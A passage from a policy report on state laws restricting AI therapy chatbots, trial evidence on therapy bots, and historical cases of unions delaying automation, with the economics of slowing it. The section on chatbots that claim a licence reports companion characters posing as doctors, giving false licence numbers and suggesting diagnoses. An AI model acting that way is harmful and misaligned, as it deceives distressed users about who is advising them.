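| Definition of therapy | Diagnosing, treating or improving mental health | Diagnosing or treating a disorder |
| AI communicating with clients in treatment | Forbidden | Allowed with a professional's review, or if the FDA had cleared the tool for that use |
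| Psychiatrists' use of AI | Outside the limits on professionals | Covered |
| Enforcement | One state department, with fines of up to $10,000 | The licensing board for the profession concerned |
| Outcome | Law since 2025 | Vetoed |

The bill would also have banned companies from advertising therapy by companion chatbots, which are programs designed to keep up a relationship with the user.

Technology companies, the state chamber of commerce, hospitals and the California Medical Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The hospitals and doctors argued that existing licensing law already prohibited AI from delivering psychotherapy, and that the bill would restrict tools that direct patients to the right care. TechNet, a technology trade group, said the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of screening when every county was short of staff. Legislators addressed some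 of these objections by allowing AI to score standard questionnaires and pass the results to a professional.

The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. Both majorities far exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which California's legislature rarely does. Therapists had backed the bill, much as truck drivers' unions had backed earlier bills that Newsom vetoed.

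Newsom did sign Senate Bill 1119, a law on chatbots and children. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), it requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits and lets harmed children or their parents sue. The law applies to products whether or not anyone calls them therapy, and it does not reserve any work for therapists.

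### Chatbots that claim a licence

Pennsylvania, which is not among the seven states, has used its existing rules against chatbots that pose as professionals. A state task force began looking for such chatbots in February 2026, and in May the state sued Character.AI. The lawsuit relies partly on a character that gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number.

Reporters then repeated the state's test on other popular companion and role-playing sites. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) also gave false licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test.

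Some of these characters were more misleading than others. The Replika character at first declined to give advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. It invented a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and a user who does that is unlikely to be deceived about its qualifications. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", by contrast, was a ready-made character with more than 1,300 followers, and it suggested that the reporter's symptoms could come from depression.

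False claims to hold a licence are the easiest part of the problem to regulate. Officials can test for them in minutes, and the behaviour of the large general chatbots suggests that companies can train or filter them out. A separate California law passed in 2025 bans AI products from implying that a licensed person is providing the care. But a chatbot that stops inventing licence numbers can otherwise carry on the same conversation, just as a chatbot can give legal advice after saying that it is not a lawyer.

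### What AI therapy can do

Early evidence came from Woebot, an app launched in 2017 that used prewritten replies to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question harmful patterns of thought. In a randomized trial with 70 college students, those who used Woebot for two weeks had lower depression scores than the comparison group. The trial was too small and short to show whether the benefit lasts or how the app performs in a crisis.

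A larger trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on a language model. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list, and published the results in 2025. Depression scores fell by about 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among those offered the chatbot and about 2.6 points among those on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more in the chatbot group.

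The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, so it does not show that Therabot can replace one. The control group was on a waiting list and knew they were receiving nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better. Staff also monitored the conversations and contacted participants when something went wrong, a safeguard that most users of commercial chatbots do not have. But for someone who would otherwise get no care, a waiting list is a fair comparison, and the result suggests that a well-designed chatbot can help. The therapists' associations supporting SB 903 named Therabot among the "AI therapists" that concerned them.

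The evidence of harm is less systematic. In a survey cited by the Assembly committee, more than 90 percent of psychiatrists and counsellors feared that companion chatbots would worsen problems such as withdrawal, delusions or self-harm in people in crisis. Half of the psychiatrists and over 70 percent of the counsellors thought AI would make mental health worse overall. These are the opinions of people who treat such patients but also compete with the chatbots. Trials usually recruit volunteers with mild or moderate problems, so they may show an average benefit while missing rare and severe harm to the people clinicians worry about most.

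### Sold as therapy, or just used as therapy

Woebot had served about 1.5 million people when its maker closed the consumer app in 2025. The company closed it because FDA authorization was difficult to get and because the app faced competition from general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which made no medical claims. The closure came shortly before Illinois's ban, so the ban cannot explain it.

The Illinois ban removed at least one product from the state. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, an app offering AI therapy, had stopped serving people in Illinois and was urging them to write to their legislators. Another app, Earkick, stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and started calling it a "chatbot for self care", which shows how easily a company can try to avoid such rules by changing a label.

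It is unclear whether a company can avoid the ban by relabelling its service. A service that improves someone's mental health could count as therapy in Illinois whatever its name, and the exemption for self-help materials may not cover a program that writes a personal reply to each user. But the Act's definition of therapeutic communication requires a "clinical or professional setting", which hardly describes someone using ChatGPT at home. To apply the Act to a general chatbot, the department would probably have to argue that answering a distressed user amounts to providing therapy. A company would reply that it sells a general assistant and, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar*, might also raise a free-speech defence.

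Far more people use these general products. In one survey cited in the California analysis, nearly half of respondents with mental health problems had used a chatbot for psychological support, and most of them found it helpful. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, nearly as many as Woebot's app had served in total.

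Laws on companion chatbots come closer to covering these conversations. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states that have passed such laws, nine of them with laws due to take effect in 2027. Common requirements include telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors and responding properly to a crisis. These rules address the behaviour alleged in the Setzer and Raine cases more directly than a licence does. But their coverage also depends on definitions, and *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted.

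### How to tell whether a ban works

A drop in the number of apps advertising therapy would show that companies obey the ban. The ban's effect on users depends on whether they see a therapist instead, turn to a general chatbot or go without help. Therapists get more work only if users come to them, and people who chose an app because it was cheap and available late at night may be the least likely to see a therapist.

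If Illinois banned an app as popular as Woebot, which has 1.5 million users, about 56,000 people would lose access, based on the state's share of the population. If one in 20 of them began weekly sessions with a therapist, those 2,800 clients would be enough for about 110 therapists seeing 25 people a week. If one in 200 did, there would be enough for about 11 therapists. So far, the bans probably do more to protect therapists from future competition, especially inside clinics, than to bring them new clients.

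Because the state laws took effect on different dates, researchers could test their effects by surveying people in Illinois and in similar states without a ban, then comparing the changes over time, as earlier studies did for Uber's arrival. The surveys would need to measure visits to therapists and use of general chatbots as well as therapy apps. If therapy apps lost users in Illinois while emotional conversations with ChatGPT grew faster there than elsewhere, the ban would mainly have moved people to products with fewer safeguards. AI companies could help by publishing counts of emotional conversations by state.

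Suicides are a poor early measure of the bans' effects, although preventing them is the strongest reason for the laws. Illinois has roughly 1,500 suicides a year. Chance alone would make that total vary by about 39, the square root of 1,500, so a year-to-year change would have to exceed about 100 deaths, or 7 percent, to stand out. A ban that reached only specialized apps could prevent several deaths, or cause several by removing help, without a detectable change in the total. Researchers could learn more from emergency visits for self-harm, which are much more common, and from sending the same test conversations to chatbots in states with and without a ban.

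## Railway firemen, printers and dockworkers: did delay help them?

American locomotive firemen, newspaper printers and dockworkers all kept work for years after machines could do it, because their unions had won contracts that limited employers' use of the machines. A licence has a different legal basis but can protect a worker in much the same way, by making someone pay for a person when a machine would be cheaper. These trades have since shrunk or nearly vanished, so we can now see who gained from the delay.

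### How many workers a delay can spare

Suppose a machine can already do a trade's work, but a rule keeps it out for ten years. Each year 4 percent of the workers retire or leave for other reasons. If employers hire nobody, the share of the original workforce still there after t years is

(1 − 0.04)ᵗ

After ten years, 66 percent of the workers remain. The other third have left in their own time and will never lose their jobs to the machine. But if employers replace everyone who leaves, the trade does not shrink, and as many people are at risk when the rule ends as before. The table shows the size of a trade that starts with 100 workers when employers replace none, half or all of those who leave.

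| Length of delay | None replaced | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 82 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 years | 66 | 82 | 100 |
| 20 years | 44 | 67 | 100 |
| 30 years | 29 | 55 | 100 |

A delay reduces the harm to a trade if fewer people eventually lose their jobs. If new workers keep replacing everyone who leaves, the delay only postpones the losses and shifts some of them onto newcomers. Workers who retire during the delay still benefit, because they collect their full pay until then. But their replacements have trained for a job that is about to disappear, much like the drivers who bought taxi medallions just before prices fell.

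The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of hiring freezes. People who leave a trade early tend to have other options, so the 66 who remain probably include most of those whom displacement would hurt badly.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A fireman shovelled coal and tended the fire on a steam locomotive. A diesel has no fire, and some railways ran their first diesels without firemen. In 1936 the firemen's union asked for a national rule, and in February 1937 most railways agreed to put a fireman on nearly every diesel, except light engines used in yards.

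The promise must have seemed minor when it was made. According to Emergency Board No. 208's *Report to the President* (1985), written by a panel appointed to settle a later rail dispute, the large railways then had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives. Six of the nine railways on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. By 1959 diesels had replaced steam, so the promise applied to the whole industry.

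The change took more than twenty years, long enough for many firemen to retire. The railways could have let the number of firemen fall as they scrapped steam engines, but the agreement made them assign a fireman to each new diesel. In February 1962 a presidential commission concluded that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. A Canadian commission had already reached the same view, and the union had accepted it there.

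Congress ordered arbitration in August 1963 to prevent a national strike. That November the arbitrators ruled that the railways could do without firemen on about 90 percent of freight and yard jobs. The dispute covered about 30,000 jobs according to the panel, or 33,000 according to Time.

Men with more than ten years' service kept their jobs until they retired. Those with two to ten years could also stay, unless the railway offered them a comparable job with five years' guaranteed earnings. Men with two years or less lost their jobs at once, with severance pay. The arbitrators' terms for this last group show that railways were still hiring firemen in late 1961 or later, when the job's future was already in serious doubt.

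By spring 1966 the railways had cut about 18,000 firemen and paid some $36 million in severance, or about $2,000 for each job removed, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Bangor and Aroostook R. Co. v. Brotherhood of Loc. F. & E* (1966). Only about 1,200 firemen accepted other positions under the award. The judge described the plan as gradual and as painless as possible, but it cut far more jobs than the roughly 2,400 that would have gone in two years if 4 percent of 30,000 firemen had left each year.

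The same judge confirmed the long-serving men's right to stay and ruled that railways did not have to fill vacancies, though an appeals court later modified the decision. The firemen therefore gained only delay for 26 years, after which the longest-serving men had their jobs protected. Recent recruits got a few years of work and a payment.

In 1985, when about 5,000 firemen's jobs were left, another presidential panel recommended ending them by attrition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The union replied that engineers, who drive the trains, learned their trade as firemen. This concern about training was reasonable, and law firms that stop hiring juniors may come to share it. But it only justifies paying for enough trainees to replace retiring engineers, far fewer than one on every train.

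The rule also could not protect railway jobs in general. Employment on the large railways fell from 2.0 million in 1920 to 780,000 in 1960, according to *Manpower in RR Operating Classifications*. A staffing rule sets how many workers each train carries, but it does not increase the number of trains customers will pay for, and may reduce it.

### Two-person crews today

Freight crews shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, made two the default minimum. Six railways and two trade groups sued, and the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them on 11 August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

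The rule lets smaller railways start running trains with one person after notifying the agency, provided the trains carry no hazardous materials. The largest railways need approval to do so, which requires a risk assessment, a public comment period and evidence that one person would be at least as safe as two.

Supporters point to the 2013 derailment in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, of a crude-oil train with a one-person crew, which killed 47 people. A single disaster cannot show that a second person would have prevented it. The agency said in 2019 that its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that this is still true. The court had to decide only whether the agency had the authority to act and had reasonably explained its choice.

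The rule looks politically secure for now. The Biden administration wrote it, and the Trump administration defended it in court. The engineers' union, BLET, thanked President Trump for that defense.

The rule protects workers in a way that resembles the 1937 agreement more than the 1963 award. It protects the conductor's position, whoever holds it, so a railway must replace each conductor who retires. If regulators eventually accept one-person or driverless freight trains, the newest conductors will be as exposed to losing their jobs as firemen were in 1962.

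### New York's newspaper printers

Printers at New York's daily newspapers set type in composing rooms largely run by their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. The historian Joshua Freeman writes in *A Useful and Remunerative Job* that the union effectively had a veto over new equipment, and that publishers began pressing for computerized typesetting in the early 1960s. A 114-day newspaper strike and lockout in 1962 and 1963 ended with strict limits on automatic typesetting, a ban on layoffs caused by it and a share of the savings for the printers.

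By 1974 the union's position was weaker. When printers at the Daily News slowed their work, managers produced the paper without them. After an 18-day lockout, the union signed an 11-year contract with the News and The New York Times. The publishers could automate as much as they liked and shrink the workforce as people left. In return, they guaranteed the existing printers jobs for life.

The guarantee covered 1,785 printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The publishers also offered $2,500 to anyone who retired and gave each printer six months of paid leave. Members approved the deal 1,009 to 41, Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported.

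The Times stopped setting type on its old Linotype machines in July 1978. If only 4 percent of the printers had left each year, about 1,500 would still have been on the two papers' payrolls then, many with little to do. The publishers therefore had good reason to pay for early retirements. They bore the cost at first, though they may have recovered some of it from readers and advertisers.

The contract fully cushioned the printers because they stopped recruiting new workers to replace themselves. The twelve years of resistance before the contract also helped, because the union could bargain with its power to block the machines. A trade that accepts automation without resisting has no comparable leverage.

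Freeman calls the security that printers and dockworkers won "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism", but he also describes who was left out. Young New Yorkers lost a well-paid trade they might have entered. Other newspaper workers lost bargaining power because managers could now publish during a strike. The News and the Post confronted their unions two decades later. The printers' national union survived only by merging with a larger one.

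### Dockworkers on two coasts

Before 1960, West Coast dockworkers' contracts limited how much cargo a sling could carry and set the size of each work gang. The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), signed by the union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers, was intended to eliminate such restrictions. In return, according to the labour history site Labor Arts, existing workers received guaranteed employment, higher wages and better benefits.

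FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* estimates that workers gained about $29 million over the six years of the agreement and that the industry saved about $200 million. If those figures are right, workers gained roughly a seventh as much as the industry saved. Men over 62 could retire early with a bonus of $7,920. Younger members had less to gain, though they would live with the consequences for longer, and over a third of the votes went against the deal.

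Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, concluded in 1979 that dockworkers had suffered only a temporary setback. Air Freight News also quotes him as saying that they accepted the machines partly because the work became easier. Fairley was judging his own work, having taken part in the negotiations, but later pay supports his conclusion. Full-time registered members earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to PMA (2025). That average covers people paid for at least 2,000 hours and comes from the employers, who have a reason to publicize high wages.

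Entry to dock work clearly resumed, since nobody working on the docks in 2024 had registered in 1960. The union gave up the jobs that machines could do but kept control of the rest, and later members joined a smaller, much better-paid trade. This was possible because cargo still needed workers to handle it and had to pass through a few ports. Printers had no comparable advantage once computers set the type.

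New York's dockworkers made a similar bargain in 1964. They accepted smaller gangs, and employers guaranteed regular workers 1,600 hours of pay a year, whether or not there was work. A levy on each ton of cargo paid for the guarantee, so shippers and their customers bore at least part of the cost.

Freeman reports that New York's waterfront had over 35,000 registered men in 1954, 21,600 in 1970 and about 8,000 in 1989. The 1989 workforce moved 50 percent more goods than the 1954 workforce, so output per worker had risen more than sixfold. The number of workers fell by an average of 4.1 percent a year, close to the rate in the attrition calculation, so ordinary departures could in principle have absorbed most of the loss, although officials had also removed casual workers from the register. The guarantee did not cover the ship suppliers, rope makers and bars that had depended on the old docks.

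| Trade | How long rules held the machine back | Workers covered | What they received | Who paid | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen | 26 years, 1937–1963 | About 30,000 jobs | Jobs for life after ten years' service; about $36 million in severance for others | Railways | Continued until the early 1960s, then largely ended |
| New York printers | About 12 years | 1,785 | Jobs for life, paid leave, $2,500 for retiring | Two newspapers | Stopped in 1974 |
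| West Coast dockworkers | Until 1960 | The registered workforce | Guaranteed work and about $29 million in gains | Employers, from their savings | Resumed later in a smaller trade |
| New York dockworkers | Until 1964 | Regular workers | 1,600 paid hours a year | A levy on cargo | The workforce fell by about 4 percent a year |

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have since resisted automation more strongly. They struck for three days in October 2024 over pay and automation, and in early 2025 ratified a contract that runs until 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals but leaves employers some room to introduce partly automated equipment alongside union workers. Unlike the 1964 guarantee, which protected particular men while letting the number of jobs fall, the ban protects the jobs themselves, so employers keep recruiting and more people are at risk if a later contract lifts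 it.

### Telephone operators, who had no such protection

In 1920, telephone operating was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed automatic exchanges for more than half of the country's network. It usually switched all the subscribers in a smaller city to dial telephones at the same time.

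*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that had automated with those that had not, which was possible because cities changed over at different times. It covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 automated by 1940. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent, and the lost jobs had made up nearly 2 percent of young women's employment.

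Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's census records ten years apart to find out what happened to existing operators. Because most women changed their names when they married, they used family trees from a genealogy website to match the records. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, then compared those differences between cities that had automated and cities that had not.

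Ten years later, operators in automated cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among those still working, automation made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely, and their occupations typically paid about 5 percent less. The census did not record earnings before 1940, so the pay comparisons use what each occupation usually paid.

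A government survey from the time covered 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work elsewhere, and about a third had no reported job. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

Young women who reached working age after automation did much better. Automation raised their employment rate by only 0.03 percentage points, effectively no change. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead, and much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

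That result is imprecise. The share of young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the margin of error for their total employment runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The data therefore cannot quite rule out that every lost operator job meant one fewer young woman at work. Newcomers also seem to have adapted less easily in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when other employers were not growing.

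Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, found another weakness, this one in the estimate of how many operator jobs disappeared. Cities about to automate had already been hiring operators faster than other cities, and the original analysis partly hid this by adjusting for each census year's population. If the analysis adjusts for 1910 population instead, the result can withstand a departure from the study's assumptions only about a third as large as before. Arora still finds that automation reduced the number of operators, and his criticism does not concern the records of individual women.

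Protecting workers from automation can be inexpensive when turnover is high, as it was among telephone operators. In cities that did not automate, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later, which implies that 13 percent left each year. If AT&T had stopped permanent hiring five years before each changeover and filled the gaps with temporary staff, about half of the operators would have left beforehand. But about 40 percent of the women over 25, whom automation hurt most, stayed for ten years, and they would have needed transfers or pensions as well as time.

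### The economic case for slowing automation

Economists usually prefer to let a cheaper method spread and to compensate the people who lose from it. But Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms can automate too quickly even by the standard of economic efficiency. Their argument depends on two facts: people who lose their jobs take a long time to move into new work, and they cannot borrow much in the meantime.

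Suppose a worker earning $50,000 loses her job, earns $30,000 a year for three years while she retrains, and then earns $50,000 again. If she could borrow freely, she could spread the $60,000 loss over 30 years and live on about $2,000 a year less, ignoring interest. Since no bank will lend on those terms, she has to cut her spending by 40 percent at once. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to how much a person already spends, a dollar is worth about 1.7 times as much to her during those three years as before or after.

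A firm deciding when to automate compares the price of the machine with the wages it will save, using its own interest rate to value future savings. It does not consider when workers most need income. Slowing automation moves some of their income into those years. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government with no better way to get money to these workers should slow automation, even if it does not want to redistribute income.

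Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Optimal Gradualism* that change from technology or foreign trade does less damage when it is gradual, because fewer workers are still in the affected jobs when it reaches full strength. They favour a temporary tax on the new technology, which the government phases out as workers adjust.

Neither argument supports a permanent barrier, and licensing laws almost never expire. A tax also raises money the government can spend on people who lose their jobs, whereas a licence leaves the extra income with its holder. Most important, a gradual transition works only if workers use the time to leave the trade and newcomers go elsewhere. Protection that keeps pay high and has no end date encourages workers to stay and newcomers to join.

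### What customers lose

The first argument against delay is that it hurts people who would have used the cheaper service. Suppose 2,000 professionals earn $100,000 each by providing a million services a year at $200. AI could provide the same service for $50, and another million people would then buy it. Existing customers would save $150 each, or $150 million a year. If demand rises steadily as the price falls, the new customers would gain an average of about $75 each, or another $75 million a year.

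If the professionals would otherwise earn $60,000 in other work, automation costs them a combined $80 million a year. Delay therefore costs customers $225 million a year to save workers $80 million. Paying each worker $40,000 a year would protect them just as well for about a third of the cost. The printers' contract and the dock agreements worked roughly this way, with employers free to use the machines and paying the workers out of the savings.

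The balance changes if the AI service is worse than the human one, or if the professionals have no other work to go to. It also depends on whether someone actually pays the compensation. The dockworkers and printers could insist on payment because they could shut down a port or a newspaper. Most paralegals and ride-hailing drivers have no such power, and governments have rarely compensated people who lose their jobs to a new technology, so delay may be the only help they can get.

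Higher prices are also the most visible part of the harm. The second million customers in the example appear in no record because they went without the service. In medicine and law, that can mean an untreated illness or a lost home. If robotaxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers, each year of delay also means more injuries, including to people who have never considered riding in one. Keeping firemen on diesels did little harm of this kind, since the trains still ran, though freight cost more. A rule that keeps help from people who have no alternative needs a much stronger justification than one that only raises prices.

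### Are students still entering exposed professions?

Early signs suggest that people are still choosing to train for work that a licence protects. First-year enrolment at American law schools rose in autumn 2025, and early applications for 2026 were up again. The record number of radiology training places in 2025 fits the same pattern. Enrolment in computing degrees, which lead to work that needs no licence, fell in autumn 2025.

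The contrast fits the idea that protection attracts newcomers, but other explanations are at least as plausible. People often apply to law school when the job market for graduates is weak. Radiologists are scarce and well paid, and computing students had already seen technology companies cut hiring. A couple of years of enrolment figures is too little data to separate these causes.

If these professions kept hiring and training at the replacement rate or above, a delay would only postpone workers' losses. A profession could avoid this by training fewer people, but incumbents' motives would be mixed, since fewer newcomers also means less competition. Taxi caps may have softened drivers' losses from Uber in this way, at passengers' expense.

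Students have the most to lose from misjudging how long protection will last. Someone who started law school in 2025 will qualify in 2028 at the earliest. If the rules delay AI until 2035, they will have at most seven years of protected pay to cover three years of tuition and lost earnings.
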